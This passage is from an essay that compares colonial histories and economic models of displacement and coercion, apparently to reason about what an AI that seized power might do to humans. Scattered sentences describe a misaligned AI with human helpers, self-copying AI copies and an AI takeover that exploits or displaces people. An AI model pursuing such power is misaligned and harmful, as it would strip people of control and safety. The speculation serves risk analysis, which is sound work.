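Britain's First Fleet landed about a thousand people, most of them convicts, at Sydney Cove in January 1788. Governor Arthur Phillip estimated that about 1,500 native people lived within ten miles. The colonists went hungry for more than two years, but they looked to ships from Britain and the Cape of Good Hope for relief and got little food from their neighbours. Phillip did need information, and he had several Aboriginal men kidnapped so that the British could learn their language. The colonists still depended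 on their neighbours much less than Plymouth's had. Britain never made a treaty with Aboriginal people, and when the settler John Batman said he had made one in 1835, the governor at the time declared it void.

About 160,000 convicts arrived over the next 80 years and supplied much of the early workforce. Free migrants followed. The *Census of New South Wales, 1891* puts the colony's population at 29,662 in 1821, 60,794 in 1833 and 130,856 in 1841. Between 1836 and 1841 it grew by more than 12 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about six years.

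Sheep spread across the land faster than colonists did. A few shepherds with a flock could occupy a district where hundreds of people lived, because the sheep fouled the waterholes and ate the plants that people dug for food. British mills would buy as much wool as the colonists could ship. Wool exports rose from 80,000 kilograms in 1821 to 1.93 million in 1835 (Australian Bureau of Statistics 1981). Australia had almost 18 sheep for every colonist by 1860 and 31 by 1890 (Australian Bureau of Statistics 1931).

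Settler numbers are a misleading measure of colonial expansion on the Australian frontier. When Queensland became a separate colony in 1859, it was seven times the size of Britain but had only 28,000 colonists, 6,000 of them in Brisbane (Buhrich, Richards et al., 2023). A few years later, its governor boasted that sheep and cattle farmers had added an area as large as Great Britain to the empire in 18 months. Aboriginal people almost certainly outnumbered colonists in many of the districts they were losing.

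### The Queensland Native Police

The colonists in those districts needed help, and they got it from Aboriginal men. The Native Police operated for about 80 years from 1849. Wallis, Burke and Meston (2023), in *Mapping project shows how extensive frontier violence was in Queensland*, count 450 officers and more than 1,000 Aboriginal troopers over that time. The troopers rode in small detachments under white officers, and their main job was to protect settlers and livestock by whatever means it took. When Aboriginal people speared farmers' animals, the farmers often called in a detachment, which set off a round of reprisals.

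Settlers said openly that they needed the force. *Queensland Frontier Wars*, an essay by Richards based on the colony's archives, quotes an 1875 government commission that concluded that "without an armed force the frontier settlement could not be maintained". The commission's job was to improve the condition of Aboriginal people. A newspaper editorial the next year argued that only a force with Aboriginal men in its ranks would be useful.

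Australian settlers therefore did need native people, but this gave Aboriginal people almost no leverage. Tlaxcala could bargain with Cortés because it was a city-state with its own army. The Native Police recruited men one at a time, usually from districts far from where they would serve, so that they would be hunting strangers. Some joined under threat or to shorten a prison sentence, and Wallis and colleagues think many apparent volunteers had few other options. About all a trooper could do was run away. Richards writes that more men deserted than joined, and that officers killed some deserters.

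A conqueror can need native fighters without having to give anything to native peoples. Colonists had to make concessions when the fighters came as a political body that could withdraw its support, but not when they came as individuals whom the colonists could replace. Humans who worked for a misaligned AI could be in either position.

Outside restraint was also weak. In 1862 the minister for the colonies in London wrote to Queensland's governor about the difference between "discriminating justice and indiscriminate vengeance", and Richards found no record of a reply. By then Queensland had its own parliament, and its leading politicians had a stake in the frontier. Evans (2023), in *Samuel Griffith and Queensland's 'War of Extermination'*, describes how Robert Herbert, the minister who built up the Native Police, belonged to a syndicate that used the force's violence to seize Gugu Badhun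 land in the north. Herbert later served for 21 years as the senior civil servant at the Colonial Office in London.

### How many people the colonists killed

Two research projects have produced very different figures. Historians at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales mapped every massacre between 1788 and 1930 for which they could find enough evidence. They defined a massacre as the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation. The final version of their map, from November 2024, has 438 sites and at least 10,657 deaths. The overwhelming majority of the victims were Aboriginal people killed by colonists.

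The team normally recorded the low end of any range, so a report of six to ten deaths counts as six. An earlier version of the map listed fewer sites but more deaths, 11,257. The total fell because the researchers lowered some very large estimates that rested on a single late source. The map also leaves out every killing of fewer than six people and every massacre that left no adequate record, so its total is a minimum.

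Evans and Ørsted-Jensen (2014), in *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, tried instead to estimate the full toll in Queensland. They used the number and lifespan of police camps, the frequency of patrols, and surviving reports of clashes and body counts. The Guardian's *Why the number of Indigenous deaths in the frontier wars matters* (2014) gives their main figures. Evans and Ørsted-Jensen projected 3,420 police "dispersals", the official word for these attacks, and 41,040 deaths between 1859 and 1898, an average of 12 per attack. In a sample of 644 clashes, 57 per cent involved the Native Police and 43 per cent settlers, so they added 2,580 attacks by settlers, at an implied 8 deaths each. With about 3,500 earlier police killings, this makes 65,180 Aboriginal dead. Some accounts, such as Monash Lens' *The 'frontier wars'*, give 66,680, but that figure includes 1,500 Europeans.

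Evans and Ørsted-Jensen call their result a statistical projection that can never be exact. A former government auditor objects in The Wild Geese's *Estimating Frontier War Casualties* that multiplying several uncertain numbers makes the answer very sensitive to each of them. If the police killed an average of six people per dispersal rather than 12, their share of the toll drops to about 20,500. Griffith University's *Mapping and tracking the Native Police in Moreton Bay and nearby districts* points out that very few patrol reports survive, so no one can check the average properly.

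But the archaeologists' newer data suggest a higher death toll. Evans and Ørsted-Jensen had assumed that a camp lasted seven years on average. Wallis and colleagues identified 165 camps, found fairly secure dates for 150 of them, and got an average of 13 years. They conclude that the police alone may have killed more than 60,000 people. That estimate holds only if the camps stayed about as violent in their later years, which seems doubtful if the police set up camps to break resistance and then move on.

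If dispersals killed 12 people on average, a large share of the 3,420 dispersals should have met the Newcastle threshold of six deaths. Yet slightly earlier statistics from the University of Newcastle list only 118 massacres in all of Queensland, by police and settlers together. Either the police concealed nearly all of their large killings, or the surviving body counts come disproportionately from the worst attacks.

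There is good evidence of concealment. Richards describes how, after a killing near Rockhampton, an officer's superiors regretted that his men had not dispersed the victims "quietly". Richards also describes another detachment burning the bodies at Irvinebank in 1884. Concealment is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. The Queensland death toll was probably in the tens of thousands, but on the available evidence 65,180 is only one plausible value. The historian Henry Reynolds had earlier estimated at least 20,000 Aboriginal deaths for all of Australia.

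### What disease did

Smallpox broke out among Aboriginal people around Sydney in April 1789, 15 months after the First Fleet landed. In 2026 Cody Nitschke and colleagues modelled how the disease could have travelled on foot between Aboriginal communities and found it extremely unlikely that an outbreak in the north would have reached Sydney. Some historians have argued that it did, and that the disease came from Makassan traders who visited the north coast from what is now Indonesia. James Cook University's *Modelling reveals Sydney's 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000 Indigenous Australians* reports the team's estimate of 40,000 to 220,000 deaths, mainly along the south-eastern coast and rivers such as the Murray. The estimate depends on how many people lived there and on the researchers' assumption that 60 per cent of those infected died.

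Nobody knows how many people lived in Australia before 1788. In 1930 the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown estimated 250,000 to 300,000, relying largely on observations from the late nineteenth century, and said the figure was probably too low. In the 1980s the economic historian Noel Butlin allowed for epidemics and arrived at about 1.1 million. *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline* (Williams, Tobler and colleagues, 2024) combines four estimates based on radiocarbon dates, genetics and the food the land could supply. It gives a median of 2.51 million, with a 75 per cent interval from 1.13 to 4.41 million. The highest of the four estimates, 5.2 million, comes from the food model and may be too high, because that model estimates how many people the land could have supported.

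The later figures are more reliable, though still far from exact. Those for 1850 to 1930 below come mostly from the demographer L. R. Smith, as reported by Williams and colleagues. The 1901 figure is from the Australian Bureau of Statistics and includes a rounded estimate of 30,000 for Western Australia, where nobody had made a full count.

| Year | Settlers and their descendants | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people |
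| --- | --- | --- |
| 1788 | about 1,000 | 300,000 to 5 million |
| 1850 | 405,000 | about 200,000 |
| 1861 | 1.2 million | 177,000 to 193,000 |
| 1901 | 3.8 million | 93,000 |
| 1930 | 6.5 million | about 80,000 |
| 2021 | 24.7 million | 984,000 |

Australia's Indigenous population has grown since 1930, but part of the recorded increase comes from people newly identifying as Indigenous, as the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander population approaching 1 million* acknowledges. The same is true in the United States.

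The share of the decline that we can attribute to killing depends heavily on the 1788 population in the first row. If 300,000 people lived in Australia then, the population fell by 220,000 up to 1930, and the 65,180 deaths that Evans and Ørsted-Jensen estimate for Queensland alone would equal about 30 per cent of the fall. If the starting population was 2.51 million, the same deaths would equal less than 3 per cent. A large population before 1788 therefore implies that disease and hunger caused far more of the decline than killing did.

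Knowing when Aboriginal people died might help to separate the causes of the decline, but the data are too thin. Williams and colleagues calculate that settlers first outnumbered Aboriginal people in about 1847, after most of the decline. But a steady fall of 3.6 per cent a year from 2.51 million would give nearly the same population curve, so their date is weak evidence of when people died.

The first epidemics, at least, did not depend on the number of settlers. The people of Patuxet died before there was an English colony in New England, probably of a disease that visiting sailors or traders had brought. A thousand colonists were enough for an epidemic at Sydney, and smallpox reached Mexico with a small conquering band. These deaths should not count as evidence of what happens to people whose labour the newcomers don't need. An AI would not spread disease merely by arriving, so a comparison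 that includes the whole population loss would overstate what these cases imply about AI.

Settler numbers probably mattered more for whether a population recovered. The Cherokees lost perhaps half their people to smallpox around 1738, but their numbers were growing again while they still had farms and hunting grounds. Some Aboriginal people around Sydney were fishing in the harbour again within about a month of the 1789 outbreak, according to Shane Ingrey, a Dharawal historian who worked on the smallpox study. Their descendants stayed near the harbour until the government moved them to a reserve in the 1880s. Most Aboriginal groups had no such chance to recover. Sheep arrived soon after the epidemics, or before the later ones, and survivors who had lost their food and water were more likely to die of the next disease. Tuberculosis and measles would have killed many people anyway, so nobody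 can say how many would have lived if they had kept their land.

### Sequence and cause

In North America, native people lost leverage and were then dispossessed in southern New England by 1675, around the Great Lakes after 1815 and in the South in the 1830s. The repetition makes coincidence less likely, but the three cases are not independent. The same expanding society was involved each time, and officials such as Jackson carried methods from one war to the next. The lost leverage was mostly military and commercial, so an explanation based only on labour would not account for why the French gave native people presents and the Americans stopped.

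In Australia, colonists displaced Aboriginal people in districts where the colonists were a small minority. They could do this because they had horses, rifles and Aboriginal troopers, and because, as Wolfe argued, settlers could replace their losses from outside.

We cannot infer from these two cases how often newcomers who do not need native people displace them, since scholars count both places as settler colonies partly because displacement succeeded there.

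These two cases also can't show what would have happened with fewer settlers. New France had few colonists and treated its native allies comparatively well, but its small population may not be the reason. Much of its land was poor for farming, and its war with Britain made those allies valuable. The French behaved differently where they wanted land. In 1729 a French commander on the lower Mississippi ordered the Natchez people to give up a village for his plantation. The Natchez killed more than 200 colonists, and the French, with help from the Choctaws, destroyed them as a nation and shipped hundreds of captives to slavery in the Caribbean. Louisiana had only a few thousand colonists at the time, though it also had enslaved Africans to grow tobacco.

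## Comparisons across colonies

In Australia and the eastern United States, settlers multiplied, had little use for native workers and ended up facing native peoples too weak to stop them. Both places had all three conditions, so we can't tell from either one which mattered most. Colonies that had only some of the conditions are more informative. Mexico had few Spaniards, who relied on native workers. South Africa had many settlers, who relied on native workers too. New Zealand's settlers came to need the Māori very little, but the Māori could fight them.

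### Mexico after 1521

Legally, the encomienda gave a Spaniard the tribute and labour of particular native towns but no title to their land. The holders lived on the maize, cloth and cacao that the towns delivered, and made the townspeople dig gold and build houses. The holders wanted the towns to survive, but after repeated epidemics only about 1 million people were left in central Mexico by the early seventeenth century. Estimates of its population in 1519 range from under 5 million to 25 million.

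As workers became scarce, the Crown began to decide who got them. In 1549 it barred encomienda holders from demanding labour, and royal officials began to allot workers through a draft, the *repartimiento*. Each town sent a few per cent of its men every week to work for low wages on Spanish farms, in mines and on building sites. The Crown ended the draft for farms in 1632. By then many landowners were hiring workers directly and using debt to keep them.

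The Crown also taxed native towns, which gave it a reason to leave them some land. *American Pentimento* (Seed 2001) treats tribute as a humiliating payment that native people made to keep their farms. In 1810 Indigenous people still made up about 60 per cent of the colony's 6 million inhabitants. Spaniards and their descendants made up 18 per cent, and most of the rest were of mixed descent.

Indigenous Australians fared far worse than Indigenous Mexicans, but the Spaniards' need for labour explains only part of the difference. Mexico started with many more people, so more survived epidemics of similar severity. The Spaniards also took land. As towns emptied, officials moved the survivors into fewer settlements, and Spaniards used much of the vacated land for wheat and cattle.

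The Spaniards behaved differently in northern Mexico, where they found silver at Zacatecas in 1546. The peoples around the mines, whom the Spaniards called Chichimecas, mostly lived by hunting and gathering in small mobile groups. They had no tribute system to take over and were hard to put to work. The Spaniards fought them for about 40 years, enslaved captives, and brought native workers from central Mexico to mine the silver. The Spaniards could not win the war, and around 1590 the government began giving the Chichimecas food and clothing in exchange for peace. In 1591 it settled about 400 Tlaxcalan families in the region as colonists.

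Both parts of Mexico had the same king, church and laws, so those cannot explain why the Spaniards taxed the central Mexicans but tried to destroy or enslave the Chichimecas. A better explanation is that the central Mexicans were useful as workers and taxpayers. The Spaniards eventually treated the Chichimecas better too, though in their case it was because fighting them was expensive.

### South Africa: taking land to get labour

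The Dutch East India Company founded Cape Town in 1652, and its colonists imported slaves from around the Indian Ocean. As the colonists spread inland to farm, they met the San, hunter-gatherers who raided their livestock. The colonists saw little use for San men as workers. Mounted parties killed adults and took children to raise as farm labour. One expedition in 1774 reported killing 503 San and capturing 241.

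The African farming peoples who lived farther east were far more numerous and had been exposed to Old World diseases for centuries. British and settler forces conquered them during the nineteenth century, but settlers never came close to outnumbering them. In 1911 South Africa had about 4 million Africans and 1.3 million white people. This ratio of roughly three to one was similar to the ratio of Indigenous people to Spaniards in Mexico a century earlier.

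Prospectors found gold near present-day Johannesburg in 1886. The ore was poor and deep, and mine owners could not raise the price of gold, so their profits depended on cheap labour. After the South African War of 1899–1902, too few Africans would work in the mines for the reduced wages, so the owners imported more than 60,000 indentured Chinese workers as a substitute. Many white voters in Britain and South Africa objected, and this political opposition forced the owners to give up Chinese labour. Nearly all the Chinese workers had gone home by 1910.

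South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 prohibited Africans from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered about 7 per cent of the country. It made an exception for Africans who worked for the white landowner. Families who had farmed white-owned land for a share of the crop had to become labourers or leave. Parliament took land from Africans partly to make them work for settlers, which differs from Wolfe's account, in which settlers take land from people whose work they do not want.

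The reserves also helped keep wages down. Mine owners paid enough to support a single man, assuming that his family grew its own food at home. African gold miners earned no more in real terms in 1969 than in 1911, even though the country's largest industry could not have run without them.

The state also distinguished between Africans who could work and those who could not. In a 1967 circular, the government declared that Africans could live in white areas only as long as they offered their labour there. It told officials to resettle the old, the unfit, widows, and women with dependent children. The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers who opposed the policy, estimated that the government forcibly moved about 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983.

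African workers in South Africa eventually gained leverage. Police broke a strike by tens of thousands of miners in 1946, but the government recognized African trade unions in 1979. In 1987 some 300,000 miners struck for three weeks, although the companies dismissed about 50,000 of them. Strikes, township uprisings and foreign sanctions helped to bring about majority rule in 1994, when the country had about 30 million Africans. The settlers' need for labour had kept Africans in the country, where they could organize, but most of those who lost land in 1913 died before majority rule.

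In neighbouring German South West Africa, now Namibia, the need for labour did not prevent genocide. The Herero rose against German rule in 1904. General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert and ordered his troops to shoot those who came back. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had argued that the Germans needed the Herero as herders and labourers. But Trotha took his orders from Berlin and had no farm or mine to run. By most estimates, well over half of the Herero died. The colony then faced the labour shortage Leutwein had predicted and forced the survivors to work.

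### New Zealand: settlers against organized resistance

When Britain annexed New Zealand in 1840, about 80,000 Māori lived there and only about 2,000 Europeans. The Māori had been buying muskets for decades and had used them in long wars with one another. The British negotiated, and more than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In the English version the chiefs gave up sovereignty, but in the Māori version, which nearly all of them signed, they granted the Crown *kāwanatanga*, roughly "governorship", and kept full chieftainship over their lands.

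At first the settlers needed the Māori, who grew much of Auckland's food and shipped wheat to Australia. But immigrants kept coming, and by 1858 there were 59,000 settlers and 56,000 Māori. That year several tribes chose a king, partly to stop land sales. War began in 1860 over a disputed land purchase, and in 1863 the British invaded the king's territory in the Waikato. Up to 18,000 British and colonial troops served at one time, against a few thousand Māori. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 Māori in trenches and bunkers beat off an attack by a force of 1,700. Some tribes fought for the government. The wars went on until 1872 and killed nearly 3,000 people, most of them Māori.

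The government confiscated more than 3 million acres, although it later returned some. The Māori lost more land through the Native Land Court, which the government set up in 1865, than they had to the army. The court replaced tribal ownership with titles held by individuals, at first no more than ten for each block. These owners could sell without asking the rest of the tribe, and the cost of surveys and hearings pushed many into debt. The Māori held about four-fifths of the North Island in 1860 and about a quarter by 1910. Their population reached a low of about 42,000 in 1896, when there were about 700,000 settlers.

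In 1867, during the New Zealand Wars, the settlers' parliament created four Māori seats and let all Māori men vote for them. Māori would have had about 15 seats in proportion to their population, so the settlers gave up little power. But the seats lasted, and there were seven at the 2023 election. In that year's census, 18 per cent of New Zealanders identified as Māori, whereas fewer than 4 per cent of Australians are Indigenous.

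The Māori could inflict heavy losses on an invader, and this probably helped them to get a treaty, seats in parliament and a slower loss of land. They still lost most of their land after settlers outnumbered them. Other differences from Australia may also have mattered. The Māori shared a language and farmed in ways that the British recognized as a sign of ownership, and Britain annexed New Zealand when humanitarian campaigners had unusual influence in London.

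### Mann on land without labour

In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (1999), the sociologist Michael Mann argues that mass ethnic killing is modern rather than a relapse into primitive behaviour. In his 2005 book of the same name, he hypothesizes that the colonizers most likely to kill or expel the native population of an area were settlers who wanted the land and had no use for native workers, whereas colonizers who lived by trade, tribute or native labour had a reason to keep native people alive.

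Mann adds that settlers killed more when they governed themselves. In an interview with Armoudian, he says that the native population fell by about 97 per cent in the United States and 95 per cent in Australia, and that the death rate was lower under the more authoritarian Spanish empire. But these percentages include deaths from disease. Cave writes in *Genocide in the Americas* that scholars generally agree disease was the main reason native populations across the Americas fell by 90 per cent or more within a century of contact. The Spanish figures for central Mexico are similar.

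Mann's hypothesis about labour fits the historical record better. It fits both central Mexico and the contrast between the San and the African farmers in South Africa. It also explains why South Africa's white parliament, which was democratic for white people, used its power over Africans to obtain workers rather than to wipe them out.

New Zealand fits Mann's hypothesis less well. Its settlers had their own parliament from 1854, wanted land, and had little use for Māori workers by the 1860s. They took the land, but neither they nor the British army tried to exterminate the Māori. The hypothesis therefore needs another condition, that cleansing must be easy enough to be worth attempting. The Herero genocide counts against Mann's claim about self-government, since the general who ordered it did not answer to settler voters. It also shows that settlers' interest in labour does not protect indigenous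 people if someone else commands the troops.

### Where Europeans could stay alive

Economists have compared many more colonies at once, but to explain why some countries are rich today. In a 2001 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues studied 64 former colonies. They argued that Europeans settled where they expected to survive, that settlers demanded laws protecting their property, and that those laws lasted and made the countries richer.

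Comparing laws with incomes would not show whether good laws make a country rich, because a rich country may have good laws since it can afford them. Separating the two requires an instrumental variable, which here means something that influenced the laws but has no other effect on income today. "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" uses the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in each colony, mostly from before 1900. It compares countries only on the differences in institutions that these death rates predict, and so tries to rule out any effect of present wealth. Its main estimate implies that raising the quality of Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could eventually make Nigeria up to seven times as rich.

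Only the first step of the argument bears on displacement. In the healthiest quarter of the colonies, where fewer than about 65 Europeans in 1,000 died each year, people of European descent made up 32 per cent of the population in 1900. In the deadliest quarter, where at least 280 in 1,000 died each year, their share was 0.5 per cent. Death rates alone account for 31 per cent of the variation in the European share. By the paper's estimate, the share is about 8 percentage points lower where the death rate is twice as high.

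Settlers and governments knew about the risk of disease. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 72 per cent of its European settlers died. A British committee considered sending convicts to an island up the Gambia River but decided it was too deadly even for convicts, who were sent to Australia instead. Malaria and yellow fever may therefore have prevented a settler colony in West Africa, regardless of how much Europeans valued West Africans' labour.

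The economist David Albouy (2012) criticized the paper's death rates in a published comment. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate based on deaths within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues gave the other 36 rates from places they judged to have similar diseases. For 16 Latin American countries, they used a rate based on 19 deaths among bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the losses of French soldiers in Mexico. For Hong Kong, they used the rate of 14.9 per 1,000 from a British force campaigning near Beijing, 1,200 miles away. British soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at a rate of 285 per 1,000.

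Albouy's other main complaint was that the paper mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who have worse food, water and shelter and so die of disease more often. It used campaign rates more often for countries that are poor today, which would exaggerate the pattern. When he dropped the borrowed rates and adjusted for whether soldiers were on campaign, the link between death rates and institutions virtually disappeared.

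Acemoglu and colleagues replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of their sample, although nineteenth-century doctors and life insurers had collected plenty of information about those places. They argued that soldiers on most of these campaigns lived much as soldiers did elsewhere, and that Albouy had misclassified at least ten cases. They found that his preferred result depended heavily on one country, the Gambia. When they capped every death rate at 250 per 1,000, their own result held even among Albouy's 28 countries.

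The cap is reasonable, since hardly anyone would move to a place where a quarter of the newcomers die each year, so a higher rate would deter few more people. But it does not correct the lower figures, such as those based on the bishops. Albouy's criticism seriously weakens precise estimates of how institutions affect income. It is less of a problem for the broad claim that disease kept European settlers out of West Africa, which plenty of direct testimony supports.

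### Dense and sparse populations

*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) compares 91 former colonies by their population density in 1500, counting only land that people could farm. Europeans made up 18.7 per cent of the population in 1900 in the sparser half, which averaged 0.8 people per square kilometre in 1500, and 4.7 per cent in the denser half, which averaged 9.1. A 10 per cent higher density in 1500 also goes with about 4 per cent lower income per person in 1995.

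The paper gives two reasons why Europeans chose extraction in densely populated places. A large population supplied workers to coerce and often came with a tax system that conquerors could take over. A large population also left less room for settlers.

The Spaniards' experience on the River Plate is the paper's best illustration. A large expedition founded Buenos Aires in 1536, in country where a few mobile native groups lived. The Spaniards could not enslave enough people to grow their food, and they starved. Within a few years the same expedition retreated upriver to Asunción, in what is now Paraguay, where more people lived and farmed. The Spaniards enslaved these people and stayed. Europeans colonized Argentina later, with more settlers and little forced labour.

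The Caribbean islands were also densely populated in 1500, and the Spaniards put the inhabitants to work. Most of them soon died, largely of European diseases. Colonists then imported enslaved Africans to grow sugar. The colonies remained extractive even after most of the large population that had first made extraction attractive had died.

*The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) objects that the density figures do not properly measure people per unit of arable land. It also finds that the negative link between early prosperity and present income disappears with another set of urbanization figures. The dispute is mainly about income, but poor density data would also make any link between density and settlement harder to detect.

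Easterly and Levine (2016), in *The European Origins of Economic Development*, collected better data on the settlers. Where possible, they measured the European share of each colony's population at least a century after first contact and at least 50 years before independence. The average was 7 per cent and very few colonies exceeded 12.5 per cent, so settlement on the Australian scale was rare.

They found that three things best predict the European share. It was higher where the native population had been sparse, where European diseases had killed a large part of it, and where the climate was temperate. After allowing for these three, settler death rates predicted little, although they mattered again when the economists added all their other variables. Southern Africa had a temperate climate and a sparse population, but European diseases did not kill large numbers of its people. That may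 be why it never became mostly European, as Australia did, and this explanation does not depend on the demand for African workers.

Easterly and Levine acknowledge that their measure of disease deaths is crude. In practice it records only whether a country is in the Americas or Oceania, so it could be a proxy for anything else those regions have in common, such as long isolation.

Acemoglu and colleagues stress that a dense population offered workers and taxpayers, while Easterly and Levine treat density mainly as a measure of native people's ability to resist. Both interpretations predict few settlers in densely populated places, so a correlation between density and settlement does not show which is right.

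### What the statistics count

The outcome in these regressions is either where Europeans settled or how rich a country is now, so none of them measures what happened to native people. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the original inhabitants of North America and New Zealand did not become rich, and that many did not survive colonialism. Easterly and Levine likewise say that income today does not measure the welfare effects of colonization. They estimate that countries where the European share of the population was 10 percentage points higher have incomes more than 40 per cent higher today. Where settlers replaced most of the native population, that figure mainly reflects the incomes of the settlers' descendants.

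The European share of the population is also a poor measure of displacement. If 100,000 Europeans move to a country with 100,000 native people, they become half the population, but in a country with 10 million they become only about 1 per cent. The share also rises when native people die, even if no more settlers arrive. A high European share could therefore mean mass immigration, a massacre, an epidemic or a country that had few people to begin with.

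The case histories are better evidence on whether colonizers' need for native labour protected native people. They suggest that this need affected whether colonizers tried to keep native people alive and nearby, but did much less to protect their land. Native military strength brought concessions in northern Mexico and New Zealand. The number of settlers mattered most for land, although Australian sheep farmers and South African landowners took huge areas while outnumbered.

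### When governments cannot find settlers

The studies discussed so far assume that settlers will go wherever they can live. Lachlan McNamee, a political scientist, argues in *Settling for Less* (2023) that governments often want to colonize a frontier but cannot get enough people to go. Choquette (2023) explains in *Le colonialisme vu d'Asie* that McNamee built his theory largely on Indonesia and China, which few theorists of settler colonialism discuss.

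In McNamee's account, governments usually send settlers to a frontier to secure land that a rival state or a rebellious minority might take, by filling it with loyal people. Indonesia moved settlers into West Papua, and China sent large numbers of Han Chinese to Xinjiang, especially after its relations with the Soviet Union broke down around 1960. But as a country gets richer, its citizens prefer cities to remote farms, and the government loses its supply of settlers. Australia had this problem in Papua and New Guinea, where few white Australians wanted to live.

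McNamee also separates settlers from the state that claims to govern them. According to Sen (2023), he argues in *Settling for less* that the "central error" of Wolfe's logic of elimination is treating the two as one. Settlers often led the killing in defiance of orders from the imperial capital. Britain, for example, wanted peace with native peoples more than its colonists did, and banned settlement west of the Appalachians.

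McNamee's theory helps explain why some displacement stopped, which Wolfe's does not. Solomon (2025), in *How Settler Colonies Fail*, objects that McNamee gives too little weight to what native people did. The objection seems fair for New Zealand, where a government deciding how much land to take had to consider how Māori fighters would respond.

A shortage of willing settlers would restrain a self-copying AI much less than a shortage of hardware would, because its copies would have no comfortable city life to give up. They could still refuse to go if their goals gave them a reason to.

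### Eight billion people

Across these colonies, newcomers tended to exploit dense native populations and displace sparse ones. Humans are now very dense, with eight billion people living at about 60 per square kilometre of land outside Antarctica. The colonies in the 2002 paper averaged 4.8 people per square kilometre of farmable land in 1500, and fewer across all their land. If the pattern carried over directly, we should expect an AI that took power to exploit humans rather than displace them.

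Whether density would protect people from an AI depends on why it protected them from colonizers. If colonizers spared dense populations because they wanted workers, then eight billion people are no safer than eight million once an AI has machines to do the work. Disease kept European settlers out of much of the tropics, but an AI cannot catch those diseases. Density would help most if it protected people by making them harder to defeat, but only while the number of people still affects who wins a war. We cannot tell from the regressions how much each of these factors contributed.

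Colonial history also has few cases of newcomers who wanted a densely settled country and had no use for its people. Russia's conquest of Circassia, on the north-eastern coast of the Black Sea, is one of the closer ones. The Circassians were farmers who had resisted for decades, and the Russian government saw them as a threat. Its commanders wanted the coast secure against the Ottoman Empire and had no plans for Circassian labour. In the early 1860s the army drove out most of the population, at least several hundred thousand people, and a great many died on the way to Ottoman territory. Too few Russians wanted to move in to replace them, and much of the land stood nearly empty for years.

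## Models of when the strong exploit, remove or bargain with the weak

Dense populations may have survived colonization because they were useful to the colonizers or because they were hard to defeat, and the historical comparisons cannot fully separate these explanations. A formal model can, because its author decides what the stronger side wants and then changes one factor at a time. But the model's result may depend on an assumption that was not true of any real colony and may not be true of AI.

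### Scarce labour and serfdom

Russian peasants were free before about 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar tried to explain why. Moscow was fighting long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars. It could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them land. The land was worth little without peasants to work it, and many peasants were leaving for better soil along the Volga, which Moscow had begun to conquer in 1552. Landowners competed for those who remained, and the government gradually ended this competition by taking away the peasants' right to move.

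Domar's model assumes that anyone can have land and that a family can farm it with little equipment. Nobody will work for a landowner for less than they could make on their own farm, and a landowner who pays that much has nothing left over. Free land, free peasants and landowners who live off other people's work therefore cannot all coexist, although any two can. The northern American colonies had free land and free farmers, and few large estates. Russia and the American South had free land and a landowning class, so the workers were unfree.

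South Africa's Natives Land Act fits the model too, because it left Africans with too little land of their own to avoid working for settlers. Domar found that others had had his idea before him, including Edward Gibbon Wakefield, a promoter of British colonization who worried that cheap land would leave colonial employers without workers.

Domar also considers how serfdom could end without a change in moral views. If the population keeps growing while technology stands still, wages fall until a free worker costs little more than a slave. Landowners then have no reason to own people and can live off rent. The slaves go free, in Domar's words, "provided they stay poor". Copying an AI would increase the supply of labour in the same way but much faster. Land and energy would become the scarce resources, and control over human workers would lose most of its value.

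Domar admits that politics is the weak point of his model. A shortage of workers gives employers more reason to coerce them, but it also lets workers demand more. The model does not show which effect is stronger, because Domar leaves the government's choices outside it. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* raises the usual objection, the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the English from 1348, yet serfdom declined afterwards. Domar suggests that the landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other landowners. He also wonders whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need a lot of land and few workers, but recorded exports of English wool fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

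Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested the idea that scarce labor leads landlords to coerce peasants, using data on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. The villages belonged to one serf society, so politics varied less among them than among countries. On balance, landlords coerced peasants more where there was more land per worker, though the effect weakened as land per worker rose. This is good evidence that labor scarcity made existing serfdom harsher, but not that it creates serfdom.

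The model has a larger gap when applied to displacement. Domar's landowners can free or coerce their workers, but they cannot remove them and use the land for something else.

### When removing people pays

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) added that option in *Strategic Mass Killings*, which examines whether a government could have an economic reason to destroy part of its own population. In their model, two groups fight a civil war, and the winner controls the government and decides how many of the losers to kill or drive out. The model treats killing and expulsion as the same thing.

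The government gets its money from taxes on what people produce and from rents on oil, minerals or other resources that need little labour. Because the winners fear another rebellion or pressure from abroad, they must give the losers at least a certain fraction of what an equal split per person would give them. Removing people costs the winners the taxes those people would have paid, but leaves fewer people to share the rents with.

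To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 people in two equal groups. Taxes bring in 0.2 per person, or 20 in all, and oil brings in 80. The losers must get half of their proportional share, which is a quarter of the total, so the winners keep 75. If the winners remove all the losers, tax revenue drops to 10, but the winners keep all of it and all the oil revenue, for a total of 90. Without the oil, removing the losers would cut the winners' income from 15 to 10.

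Mass killing can be profitable only if λ, the fraction the winners must honour, is greater than τ, the share of government revenue that comes from taxes. In the example, λ is 0.5 and τ is 0.2, so this condition is met. Without oil, τ is 1, which λ cannot exceed, so mass killing is never profitable.

That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because outsiders may step in. Each further death is worth more to the winners than the one before, so they either kill as many people as outsiders will tolerate or kill nobody. They kill only if the number that outsiders will tolerate exceeds

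M* = N − V × [λ(1 − τ)] / [τ(1 − λ)],

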